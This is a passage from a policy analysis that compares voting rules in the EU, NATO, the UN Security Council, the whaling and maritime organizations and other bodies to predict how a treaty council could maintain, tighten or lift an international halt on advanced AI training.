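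Ovádek sees the same method in defense policy, where the Commission has presented joint procurement as an internal market matter to avoid a veto. The internal market has used QMV since 1987. In the farm tariff cases of the 1970s, the Council changed the legal basis for the opposite purpose, to restore a veto.

Finally, willing governments can go ahead without the rest. Enhanced cooperation lets nine or more member states use the EU's institutions for a common policy, and 24 used it for the Ukraine loan. Governments can also sign a separate treaty outside the EU, though Ovádek warns that such agreements receive less scrutiny. FIIA, a Finnish research institute, doubts that these methods are enough, because EU procedures give a government more chances to threaten a veto than the others can bypass.

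These workarounds affect estimates of the formal rule's effect. If the Commission moves the most contested proposals from unanimity to QMV, the remaining unanimity cases are easier and the QMV cases are harder. The measured difference in speed then shrinks, even if vetoes still obstruct decisions as much as before where they apply. This may partly explain why Kaveshnikov and Domanov found no effect of the voting rule after 2004. Statements by 26 governments create a different problem. A researcher who counts only formal decisions would miss them, and one who counts every text would record a vetoed statement as adopted.

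A study that compares formal rules therefore measures the effect of a veto after governments have done what they can to get around the veto. Unanimity might hinder an organization more than it hinders the EU if that organization has fewer alternatives, such as a single treaty and no provision for smaller groups to act.

### The debate after Hungary's election

Orbán's defeat ended his 16 years in power and removed the EU's most frequent user of the veto. It also divided opinion on whether the rule still needed changing. The day after the election, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for majority voting in foreign policy, as Benton reports in *Is the EU ready to drop unanimous voting?*. Human Rights Watch also argued that Hungary was not the only government to obstruct foreign policy and would not be the last. Countries other than Hungary cast 27 of the 48 vetoes on the list,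 which supports this argument. Like Orbán, Magyar opposed fast-tracking Ukraine's membership and intended to keep buying Russian energy.

The quickest legal route is a passerelle clause, a treaty provision that lets governments move a subject from unanimity to QMV without amending the treaty. Bruegel's *Europe beyond unanimity on security* (2026) urged them to use the foreign policy passerelle immediately, before another government adopted Orbán's methods. But activating a passerelle requires unanimity, and the EU has used one only once, in 2004, for visas and border controls. The foreign policy clause also does not cover defense or the budget, so using it would have prevented the veto on sanctions but not the one on the Ukraine loan.

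On 1 September 2026, Euronews reported that eleven governments had written to Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, asking for limits on the veto. The signatories were Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*, they wanted more constructive abstention, an end to linking foreign policy with unrelated disputes, and a review of what the existing treaties allow. Sixteen governments did not sign, and any one of them could block the passerelle.

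Support for majority voting also varies with the subject. In October 2025, the Netherlands rejected Costa's plan to open stages of Ukraine's membership talks by qualified majority (Euromaidan Press, *Kyiv's EU hopes collide with Dutch veto defense at Copenhagen summit*, 2025). The Dutch and Swedish governments have also said they would never give up their vetoes on tax. Maggi and Morelli's model predicts such differences between subjects.

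Several small and medium-sized states fear that large countries would dominate them. Cyprus and Greece are particularly attached to their foreign-policy vetoes. Sander Smit, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argues that majority decisions could override national interests and bypass national democracy. EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* (2026), a response to the eleven governments' letter, raises the objection that abstaining is no substitute for the right to refuse a common position. A government that abstains constructively still lets the EU speak in its name. The Centre for European Reform warns that repeatedly outvoting a country on sensitive matters could strengthen hostility to the EU there.

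A group of experts appointed by the French and German governments proposed two safeguards. The first would let a government object that a decision threatened a vital national interest, much as under the Luxembourg Compromise. The other governments would then vote by QMV on whether to refer the matter to the European Council, so an objection alone would not be a veto. The second would change the QMV thresholds to, for example, 60% of member states and 60% of the population. A proposal would then need 17 of 27 states instead of 15, and opponents would need more than 40%, instead of 35%, of the population to block it. Small states would gain influence relative to large ones, but a coalition of many small states could block decisions more easily.

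## Case studies of disarmament, security and whaling bodies

EU laws mostly regulate markets, where a government that loses one vote can hope to win the next. Disarmament and security bodies deal with matters closer to national survival, which is one reason governments often keep a veto in them. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) has kept a worldwide ban in force for 40 years, although some members have tried to end it. A halt body would be more like these organizations than like the EU Council.

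A single case can't separate the effect of the voting rule from the effect of the dispute, because nobody can rerun the dispute under a different rule. Cases are most informative when governments have taken the same question to two bodies with different rules.

### The Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament, a forum of 65 states in Geneva, decides everything by consensus, including its yearly program of work. Its members completed the Chemical Weapons Convention this way in 1992. In August 1996, India blocked the conference from adopting a nearly final text of a treaty banning nuclear tests. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

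In the 30 years since, the conference has produced no treaties. It came closest in May 2009, when members agreed on a program of work that included talks on a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. Pakistan then blocked the procedural decisions needed to start work, because a ban on new production would have left it with a permanently smaller stock than India's.

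The best rival explanation for the deadlock in the Conference on Disarmament is that the major powers did not want the treaties on offer. For years, China would discuss fissile material only alongside weapons in space, which the United States refused to negotiate about. The conference also had the same consensus rule in the early 1990s, when it was productive. So the rule doesn't explain why the deadlock began when it did, though it does explain why Pakistan alone could block progress in 2009.

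The Arms Trade Treaty gives a cleaner comparison because the dispute stayed the same and only the voting rule changed. On 28 March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty at a UN conference that decided by consensus. Five days later, the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3.

However, adoption by majority did not bind the objectors. The test-ban treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. India is one of them, so although it could not block the treaty's adoption in the General Assembly, it can still block its entry into force. The treaty is still not in force. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, with one against. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the talks, and none has joined.

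### NATO in 2003

NATO's best-known deadlock was over the defense of Turkey. In January 2003, the United States asked the allies to start planning for a possible Iraqi attack on Turkey during the coming war. France, Germany and Belgium objected that planning would imply that war was inevitable while the UN was still discussing it. They formally blocked the plans on 10 February, and Turkey requested consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty the same day.

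The allies bypassed the veto within six days by moving the question to NATO's Defense Planning Committee, where France had not sat since 1966. Germany and Belgium then dropped their objections. The delay lasted about a month, and Iraq never attacked Turkey. France, Germany and Belgium said throughout that they would defend Turkey if necessary, and their dispute with the other allies was over the invasion of Iraq. Because NATO decides by consensus, they could use a routine planning request as leverage in that dispute.

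NATO's consensus rule has not always made decisions slow. On 12 September 2001, about a day after the attacks on the United States, the allies declared that the attacks could count as attacks on them all.

Admitting new members to NATO takes longer because every existing member must also ratify. Finland and Sweden both applied on 18 May 2022, and by that fall 28 of the 30 allies had ratified both applications, all except Turkey and Hungary. Finland joined after less than 11 months and Sweden after almost 22. Turkey wanted Sweden to act against Kurdish militants and wanted fighter jets from the United States, which approved the sale within days of Turkey's ratification in January 2024. Both applications faced the same rule at the same time, so the 11-month difference reflects what the holdouts wanted from each applicant and from third parties.

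### How fast security organizations respond to crises

Heidi Hardt's *Time to React* (2014) draws on interviews with nearly 50 ambassadors to compare how quickly the African Union, the EU, the Organization of American States and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe responded to crises. All four normally decide on peace missions by consensus, but some responded faster than others. Hardt attributes much of the difference to personal relations, because ambassadors who know and trust one another settle matters informally before any meeting.

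Hardt's comparison shows that organizations that decide in much the same way can differ greatly in speed, but it can't show what effect a majority rule would have had. The sample of four organizations is small, and ambassadors may overrate the importance of their relations with one another. Response times also leave out the crises in which a veto prevented any mission.

After an organization decides to act, its members must also carry out the decision. Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman (2021), in *Only as Fast as Its Troop Contributors*, measured how long governments took to send soldiers to UN missions that the Security Council had already approved. Governments that relied on UN payments or felt the effects of the conflict sent troops sooner, and those that needed parliamentary approval took longer. The Council's voting rule does not affect this delay.

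### The Security Council before and after the Cold War

Forethought summarizes the Security Council's rule as nine votes out of 15 plus unanimity among the five permanent members. In practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. The Council numbers its resolutions consecutively, which makes them easy to count:

| Period | Resolutions | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1989 | 646 | 15 |
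| 1990–2024 | 2,121 | 61 |
| 2024 alone | 46 | 46 |

In *An Agenda for Peace* (1992), UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali counted 279 vetoes up to 31 May 1990 and none in the two years that followed. Vetoes have since returned. In 2024 they stopped seven draft resolutions, on subjects including Gaza, Sudan and weapons in outer space. (The 279 counts each permanent member's vote separately, so the two figures are not directly comparable.)

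The Council's output quadrupled without any change to the veto. Relations among the permanent members had changed, and so had the number of civil wars that came before them. If the Council had abolished the veto in 1990, researchers would probably have credited the reform with the whole increase. Output has since fallen much less than the renewed use of the veto might suggest, partly because a large share of resolutions renew existing missions and sanctions.

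A veto's effect also depends on what happens if the Council decides nothing. In August 1990 the Council imposed sanctions on Iraq with no end date, so lifting them required a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto. The legal scholar David Caron (1993) called this power a "reverse veto". The sanctions lasted until May 2003.

Later Security Council resolutions often had expiry dates, which let a single permanent member end a measure by vetoing its renewal. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The panel closed when its mandate expired, but the sanctions stayed in force because they had no expiry date.

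The 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear program combined the two arrangements. It lifted sanctions, but any party to the nuclear deal could start a 30-day countdown, after which the sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany started the countdown in August 2025. A draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes in favor and nine against, and they returned in September. Russia and China, which had voted for the draft, rejected the sanctions' return as invalid.

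### Majority votes on chemical and nuclear weapons

During the Syrian war, states voted under two different rules on whether investigators should identify who was using chemical weapons. In 2015, the Security Council set up a joint team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to do this. Russia vetoed the team's renewal three times in October and November 2017, and its work ended.

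The OPCW's members have no veto. On matters of substance they must first try for consensus, then wait 24 hours, and can then decide by two thirds of those present and voting. In June 2018, they voted 82 to 24 to let the organization name the perpetrators of attacks, 11 votes more than they needed. The vote restored a function that a veto had ended about seven months earlier.

However, the coalition owed much to recent events. Between the Russian vetoes and the vote, a nerve agent had poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury, and dozens of people had died in an attack on the Syrian town of Douma. Britain then persuaded many governments that rarely attended to send delegations. The two-thirds rule made the decision possible, but the same proposal might have failed a year earlier.

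The states that lost the vote continued to resist. Russia and others opposed the next budget, which included money for the new investigators, and lost by 99 votes to 27. Syria refused to let the investigators in, so they worked from samples, interviews and other evidence. In April 2020 they concluded that the Syrian air force was responsible for three attacks in 2017. A year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15. Syria still did not comply, and real cooperation began only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

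The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has 35 members and decides most questions by simple majority, though Forethought lists the budget and the choice of director general among those that need two thirds. Its votes on Iran show a similar pattern:

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Iran's next steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Iran has broken its safeguards obligations | 22 | 1 | 12 | Reopens its enrichment plant at Natanz |
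| February 2006 | Refer Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | Stops allowing extra inspections |
| June 2022 | Iran must explain traces of uranium | 30 | 2 | 3 | Removes 27 cameras |
| June 2025 | Iran is again in breach | 19 | 3 | 11 | Announces a new enrichment site |

Iran might have taken some of these steps anyway. As the target of the votes, it also had more reason to resist than a member that loses a vote on a common rule. It suspended all cooperation with the agency in July 2025, but Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites after the board's vote, so the vote was at most one cause.

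The board needed only a simple majority to declare Iran in breach, but it took more than three years to do so after Iran's secret sites became public in August 2002. For much of that time, its members preferred to decide by consensus while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran.

### How three quarters of the votes banned whaling

Of all international bodies, the International Whaling Commission (IWC) has the longest record of a ban that a majority imposed and a minority wanted to lift. Under the *1946 Whaling Convention*, each IWC member has one vote. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of those voting, but changes to the Schedule, which contains the binding rules on catches, need three quarters.

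In 1972, a UN conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission rejected the idea that year by six votes to four. US congressional hearings describe the decade of campaigning that followed (Subcommittee on Human Rights and International Organizations, 1982). *The "Whale War" Between Japan and U.S* traces the growing confrontation between the two governments back to the American proposal for a moratorium.

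The commission finally voted for the ban on 23 July 1982, by 25 votes to 7 according to Reuters. Five members abstained. The ban received 78% of the votes cast, narrowly above the three-quarters required. If two of the abstaining members had voted no, the share would have fallen to 73.5% (25 of 34) and the ban would have failed.

The voting rule was the same in 1972 and 1982, but the commission's membership more than doubled between the two votes, mostly through states that didn't hunt whales. The decision therefore resulted mainly from a change in who voted, which an organization open to any state can't easily prevent.

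The moratorium set catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season and required the commission to complete a scientific assessment by 1990 at the latest, then consider other limits. It had no expiry date, so the zero limits would continue until a three-quarters majority voted to change them, even though many governments understood the moratorium as a pause.

### The same majority to end the ban

Requiring a three-quarters majority both to adopt a ban and to remove one strongly favors whichever policy is already in place. Supporters need 75% of the vote to adopt a ban but just over 25% to keep it. At any level of support in between, the commission keeps its existing policy. The gridlock interval in the spatial model works the same way.

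The recorded votes show how far each side has been from its goal:

| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Share in favor | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Moratorium on commercial whaling | 25 | 7 | 78% | 75% |
| 2006 | Declaration that the moratorium is no longer necessary | 33 | 32 | 51% | over 50%, not binding |
| 2018 | Japan's package to allow commercial whaling | 27 | 41 | 40% | 75% |
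| 2024 | Whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic | 40 | 14 | 74% | 75% |

Japan began asking for exceptions soon after the ban took effect. In 1989 the commission refused to let four Japanese coastal villages kill 320 whales (Los Angeles Times' *Japan Protests Whale-Hunting Moratorium*). The chair of the scientific committee resigned in 1993 because the commission was ignoring the committee's advice. In 1994 the commission accepted the scientists' method for setting safe catch limits, but members never agreed on how to inspect the hunt.

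The St Kitts and Nevis Declaration of 2006 included a complaint about 14 years of such talks. Green Left's *Whaling moratorium threatened* describes the vote on the declaration as the first that the pro-whaling side had won in 20 years. The declaration received 33 of the 65 votes cast, but lifting the ban would have taken 49.

A simple majority rule might not have ended the ban in 2006. At that year's meeting, a Japanese request for a coastal whaling quota failed by 30 votes to 31, so a few governments were willing to criticize the ban but not to authorize catches. Each side had also recruited members for years and would have had more reason to do so under a simple majority, so the vote might have gone either way.

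In 2018, Japan proposed ending the moratorium and letting the commission adopt measures by simple majority, as Courthouse News reports. The proposal lost by 41 votes to 27 (Earth Island Institute's *IWC Rejects Japan's Push for Commercial Whaling*), so it would have failed under a simple majority too. The best rival explanation for the moratorium's survival is that most members wanted it for most of the 40 years. But the 60% who defended it in 2018 would have been too few to adopt it that year if it had not already existed.

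The same threshold has kept supporters of whale protection from going further. Governments have argued over a South Atlantic sanctuary since the 1990s (Rhein-Zeitung's *Walschutzgebiet im Südatlantik scheitert erneut an Blockade* (2026)). In 2022, several pro-whaling governments stayed away from the room, and the meeting lacked the quorum for a vote. In 2024, the sanctuary failed by one vote (Kämmerer's *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026* (2026), written for the campaign group Pro Wildlife). It failed again in October 2026.

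At that October meeting, in Hobart, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that could have led back to commercial hunting. Alberts (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that the resolution needed only a simple majority to pass, but its supporters withdrew it on the last day. The campaign group OceanCare adds in *Verbot des kommerziellen Walfangs bleibt bestehen* that Antigua and Barbuda then tried and failed to block the commission's budget.

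### Objection, exit and what outvoted states did

A member that loses a Schedule vote can object within 90 days, and the change then doesn't bind it. An objection also gives the other members extra time to object, so that no member has to accept a limit that a competitor has escaped. When Australia objected to a rule on sperm whales in 1951, the other changes took effect on 18 November, but the disputed one didn't take effect until 20 February 1952 (*Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention*).

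Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium. (EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* adds Chile, but the Schedule itself lists only those four.) Their later choices differed:

- Peru withdrew its objection in 1983.
- The Soviet Union stopped commercial whaling in 1987.
- Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial hunting in 1993.
- Japan withdrew its objection in stages and ended commercial whaling in 1988.

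Japan gave way largely because the United States threatened to cut Japan's fishing quotas in American waters; the vote alone had not been enough. But the United States was already reducing those quotas to benefit its own fleet, and by 1988 Japan had lost them anyway, which removed much of its reason to comply.

Japan also used an article of the convention that lets governments issue permits for scientific whaling. It began a research hunt in the Antarctic in the 1987–88 season and sold the meat. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the program it examined was not for purposes of scientific research. Japan stopped for one season and then started a new program.

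Iceland did not object in 1982, when a letter of objection would have exempted it from the whaling moratorium. It left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation against the moratorium. The members accepted the reservation by 19 votes to 18, which gave Iceland the exemption, and it resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

After the 2018 defeat, Japan's vice-minister for fisheries, Masaaki Taniai, threatened withdrawal (Barnett, 2018, *Japan's commercial whaling bid rejected by IWC*). Japan announced its exit that December, left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. Outside the convention it could no longer claim a right to scientific whaling in the Antarctic, so it now hunts only in its own waters. Japan lost less by leaving than it might appear, because the Antarctic fleet was old and needed subsidies, and politicians from whaling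 towns gained a commercial hunt at home. Domestic politics may explain the timing of the exit as well as the lost vote does.

The right to object probably kept some members from leaving the commission at once, but it also meant the ban never bound the most determined whalers. The ban still had a large effect. Only Norway, Japan and Iceland still allow commercial whaling, and Iceland's government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that could end it there (AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026)). Falling demand for whale meat and the cost of distant fleets must account for part of the decline in whaling.

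Large states can also refuse to join. At the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, delegates could vote on a text only after two thirds of them had agreed that all efforts at consensus had failed (Lockwood Payton 2010, *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*). In 1982 they adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4. The United States voted against it and has never joined, even though other governments rewrote the rules on deep-sea mining in 1994 to meet its objections.

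### A majority vote to postpone shipping rules

Majorities can also vote to delay. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) voted 63 to 16 to approve the draft of its Net-Zero Framework, a fuel standard and emissions charge for international shipping (India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*). They met again in October to adopt it. Adoption required two thirds of the votes cast by the 108 parties to the relevant part of the IMO's pollution convention.

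Delegations did not get to vote on adopting the shipping decarbonization rules. Brazil asked for that vote, but Saudi Arabia then called for one on adjourning the meeting for a year, and procedural motions come first under the rules of procedure (Seas At Risk, *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*, 2025). The adjournment passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. It needed only a simple majority, and another 27 delegations that could not vote on adoption could vote on adjournment (Mongabay, *Nations delay vote on shipping decarbonization rules after fierce US resistance*, 2025).

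The framework might have failed even without the adjournment. If the 49 who voted against delay were its only supporters, 25 votes against adoption would have been enough to defeat it. But Seas At Risk, which campaigned for the framework, points out that some governments that voted for delay or abstained were not opposed to it. The motion to adjourn let those governments avoid voting on the framework itself, and opponents did not have to find the third of votes needed to block adoption.

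American pressure is the obvious alternative explanation, since the United States had threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. Greece and Cyprus abstained, which broke the EU's common position. BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, suggests that the agreement was already weaker in April than its 63 votes implied, because many states with strong views had abstained.

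Under the IMO's tacit procedure, amendments take effect unless enough governments object. The United States also wanted to replace this procedure with one requiring two thirds of the parties to accept in writing (Renewable Matter's *United States halted the adoption of the Net Zero Framework*). Undecided governments that stayed silent would then have counted against the rules.

IMO (2025) announced that members would use the extra year to work toward consensus. But a working group closed in November 2026 without an agreed text, although most of the states that spoke still supported the original design (Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026)). The IMO then gave the day reserved for the adoption vote, 4 December, to the regular committee, so adoption could not happen before 2027 (Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026)).

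The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote. He said members were looking for a compromise, and that forcing a result at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to put into practice (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). This is the compliance problem again, since ships sail under the flags of the governments that would have lost the vote. Supporters may also have doubted that they still had two thirds. Without a vote, outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

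Talks will resume in April 2027 on a different text, with rules that would take effect in 2029 instead of 2027. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) finds that the new text is also weaker in several respects. The text replaces the two emissions targets with a single one that would split at an unspecified later date, and it would let shipping companies invest in clean projects for profit instead of paying into a common fund. Tonga has warned that the text only moves the main disputes to the next session, where they may be impossible to settle.

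## What the findings predict for a body that can lift an AI halt

The whaling and shipping votes depended heavily on which policy stayed in force while governments disagreed. Proposals for an AI halt differ on which policy that would be. Researchers and campaigners, not governments, wrote the proposals discussed here.

### Voting rules in the proposals

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) allows that the council may never gain other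 members. A technical body would monitor AI chips and adjust the limits, but either council member could veto its decisions.

An alternative, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft has similar limits but a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. The council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide most questions by simple majority. No member, including the United States and China, would have a veto.

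| Decision | Scher and colleagues, council of 2 | If Anyone Builds It, council of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the agreement, for example to end the halt | Both members | No state in the treaty objects |
| Change the computing limits | Technical body, unless a member vetoes | Simple majority, on a proposal from the secretariat |
| Exempt a safe use from the limits | Technical body, unless a member vetoes | Two thirds |
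| Tighten the limits in an emergency | Director-general alone for 30 days, then both members | Director-general alone for 30 days, then simple majority |
| Inspect a suspected site | Both members | Simple majority |
| Find that a state broke the rules | Both members | Simple majority |
| Sabotage or attack a violator's AI facilities | Any single state | Any single state |

In the council of 15, raising the computing limit for everyone would be easier than exempting one harmless use, such as medical AI. An exemption needs two thirds of the council, while raising the limit needs only a majority of the members voting. If ten members attend, the minimum for a valid meeting, six votes could be enough. A large enough increase would end the halt in practice, although any state in the treaty could block a formal end by objecting.

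The draft reserves "fundamental revisions" for the amendment procedure, so governments would probably argue over whether a given increase is fundamental. EU governments argued similarly over the legal basis of farm tariffs. The director-general could also prevent a vote by not proposing the increase.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty, under which work on a model stops only if the model is too dangerous. National AI safety institutes, which test models for governments, would decide when states must pause development. The clause on pausing gives no voting rule for the institutes. It also leaves unclear whether development stops or continues by default if they disagree. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model is not too risky, which suggests that development stops. But states have to pause development only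 if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that it continues.

Other proposals tie the limits to a date or a condition. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would have members review the limit at least once a year. Under the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), the riskiest development would be illegal until adequate safety controls exist. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* would let an agency lower the limit to offset better algorithms, or raise it if that is safe. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. A treaty that sets a condition still needs a voting rule, because members may disagree about whether safety controls are adequate.

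### What happens if members disagree

Both MIRI-linked drafts have unlimited duration, so the halt continues if members cannot agree to lift it. Negotiators could instead let the halt expire on a set date unless members renew it, as the Security Council does with many of its missions. A demanding voting rule then has the opposite effect. In a council of 15 where everyone votes, these are the votes needed to keep the halt:

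| Voting rule | If the halt continues until members lift it | If it expires unless members renew it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 8 | 8 |
| Two thirds | 6 | 10 |
| Three quarters | 4 | 12 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 15 |

In a fifteen-member body with a three-quarters rule, four members can keep an indefinite halt in place against the wishes of the other eleven. If the halt expires unless renewed, the same four votes are enough to end it. Whether a halt continues or expires by default therefore matters under every voting rule except a simple majority.

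If negotiators made a target like the 20 years in *A Narrow Path* an expiry date and required unanimity for any change, any single member could block attempts to lift the halt early, and could also end it after 20 years by refusing to renew it.

Scher and colleagues use both defaults in one agreement. The halt continues until both powers agree to end it, but the director-general's emergency restrictions lapse after 30 days unless both approve them. Either power can therefore end an emergency restriction by doing nothing. Routine changes by the technical body stand unless a member vetoes them, so an urgent restriction is harder to keep in place after a month than a routine one.

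### Predictions for four decisions

The predictions below assume a halt that continues until members lift it, and a council with enough members for the voting rule to matter.

| Decision | Voting rule | Prediction | Rough size | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the halt | Unanimity | Halt can outlast majority support for it | 1 of 15 can keep it | High for direction | Spatial model (Schulz and König) |
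| Lift the halt | Two thirds or three quarters | Same, but weaker | 6 or 4 of 15 can keep it | High for direction | Whaling votes |
| Lift the halt | Simple majority | Halt ends sooner, and new members can change the result | Unknown | Moderate | Whaling votes |
| Tighten it | Unanimity | Proposals fail more often, even if all would gain | 8 to 48 points fewer first proposals pass | Moderate for direction, low for size | Experiments by Miller, Vanberg and Montero |
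| Tighten it | QMV or simple majority | More proposals pass, but losers may not comply | Unknown | Moderate | Maggi and Morelli; EU refugee scheme |
| Update technical limits | Unanimity | Slower than under QMV | Between no difference and 4.8 times as long | Moderate for direction, low for size | Häge; Golub and Ovádek; Schulz and König |
| Update technical limits | Adopted changes take effect unless enough members object | Changes take effect routinely | From 0 of 6 amendments to nearly all | Moderate | Maritime safety amendments |
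| Act on a violation | Unanimity, with the accused voting | Almost no action against a council member | Near-complete block | High | Security Council votes on Syria |
| Act on a violation | Two thirds or simple majority | Formal finding likely, compliance doubtful | Months to years | Moderate | Votes on Syria and Iran in the chemical weapons and nuclear agencies |

The predictions about lifting the halt are fairly certain in direction because they follow from counting votes. But no study of voting rules can predict how long the halt would last, because that depends on how long a blocking minority stays opposed. The whaling moratorium has lasted more than 40 years, but for most of that time a majority also wanted it.

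Unanimity would also let a member that benefits from the halt demand concessions before agreeing to lift it. In the Bilbao experiment, the player with the best fallback got the best offers under unanimity. The equivalent in an AI halt would probably be the power that expects to be behind if the race resumes. It could ask for chips, technology or a concession on something unrelated, as Turkey did over Sweden's entry to NATO.

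The laboratory results probably overstate how often a veto would block a useful change to tighten the halt. The students could not talk to each other, while two governments with a direct channel could negotiate before anyone made a formal proposal. But the governments would also have to agree on how dangerous the latest systems are, which is harder than agreeing on how to divide a sum of money.

Decisions about technical limits are the most like those researchers have studied, since they are frequent, specialized and mostly of limited importance individually. The limits may need very frequent revision, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation by Heim and Koessler to review computing thresholds every couple of months. Domestic laws usually avoid a vote by delegating revisions. The EU's AI Act leaves them to the EU AI Office, and an executive order by US President Joe Biden left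 them to the secretary of commerce. A halt body could also delegate revisions, if governments trusted an agency with a decision that could end the halt.

How the two-member council handles violations would depend on who is accused. Because decisions must be unanimous and Scher and colleagues make no exception for an accused member, neither power could order an inspection of the other or obtain a finding against it without its consent. The two powers might agree quickly, however, to act against a third country. The unanimity rule would therefore protect the most important potential violators but not smaller ones.

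The draft also sets short deadlines for an accused state, which must reply to a complaint within 36 hours, explain itself within five days, and admit inspectors within 24 hours once the council calls for an inspection. It sets no deadline for the council to decide.

If the council did not act, any state with credible evidence could respond alone, as a last resort with cyberattacks or air strikes. Scher and colleagues hope that quick procedures would persuade governments to wait for the council. A deadlock over a violation could therefore leave one government to decide by itself whether to use force. The council would review any attack afterwards, but a council member could veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

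### An illustration in days

Before the Lisbon Treaty, the EU proposals that Häge followed from unanimity to QMV took a median of 580 days. If a halt body's proposals took as long under unanimity, three estimates from EU research suggest very different times under QMV.

If the rule has no effect, as Häge's raw comparison suggests, the median remains 580 days. Golub and Ovádek's estimate for the early 1970s gives a hazard rate about 1.7 times as high under QMV for proposals that are 90 days old. If the hazard rate under each rule stays constant over time, the median is inversely proportional to it, so QMV reduces the median to 580 / 1.7 = 341 days. Schulz and König's figure of 4.8 is a ratio of waiting times, so it gives a median of 580 / 4.8 = 121 days.

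Golub and Ovádek's full formula, in which the advantage of QMV grows with a proposal's age, gives about 316 days if the hazard rate under unanimity is constant. The simplification therefore makes little difference here, far less than the uncertainty about which study to believe.

METR, an organization that tests AI models, tracks their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half of the time. The table compares the three medians with an illustrative pace at which time horizons double every 3.6 months, or 110 days. Its last column uses a historical estimate, cited by Scher and colleagues, that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year.

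| Assumed effect of QMV | Median | Growth in time horizons at the assumed pace | Computation needed today to match a model trained at the 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 580 days | 39-fold | 5.7 × 10^24 |
| Hazard rate 1.7 times as high | 341 days | 9-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 4.8 times as fast | 121 days | 2-fold | 1.4 × 10^24 |

A halt is meant to stop this growth, so it would change the assumed pace. The growth figures therefore apply to decisions members must make before a halt takes effect, or to developers it does not reach. Once a halt is in force, better training methods are the more relevant problem, because they let developers build stronger models without exceeding the limit.

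If training methods keep improving at the historical pace, then after 580 days a run at the limit could produce a model that would take slightly more computation to train today than gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI trained with about 5 × 10^24 operations. The draft also restricts research on better methods, so the limit should erode more slowly if governments enforce it. But progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary computation by an estimated factor of 7.2 on its own.

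Some proposals would also take much longer than the median. With a constant hazard rate and a median of 580 days, a quarter of proposals would stay pending for more than three years and a tenth for more than five.

At these rates, most emergency restrictions would lapse before the council approved them. If the median decision takes 580 days, the chance of one within 30 days is about 4%. The chance rises to about 6% with a median of 341 days and 16% with a median of 121. A council of two would probably deal with an emergency much faster than the EU passes a law. NATO's allies took about a day to reach a decision in September 2001, though they agreed about what had happened. If the United States and China read the evidence differently, 30 days might not be enough.

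### How well the evidence transfers

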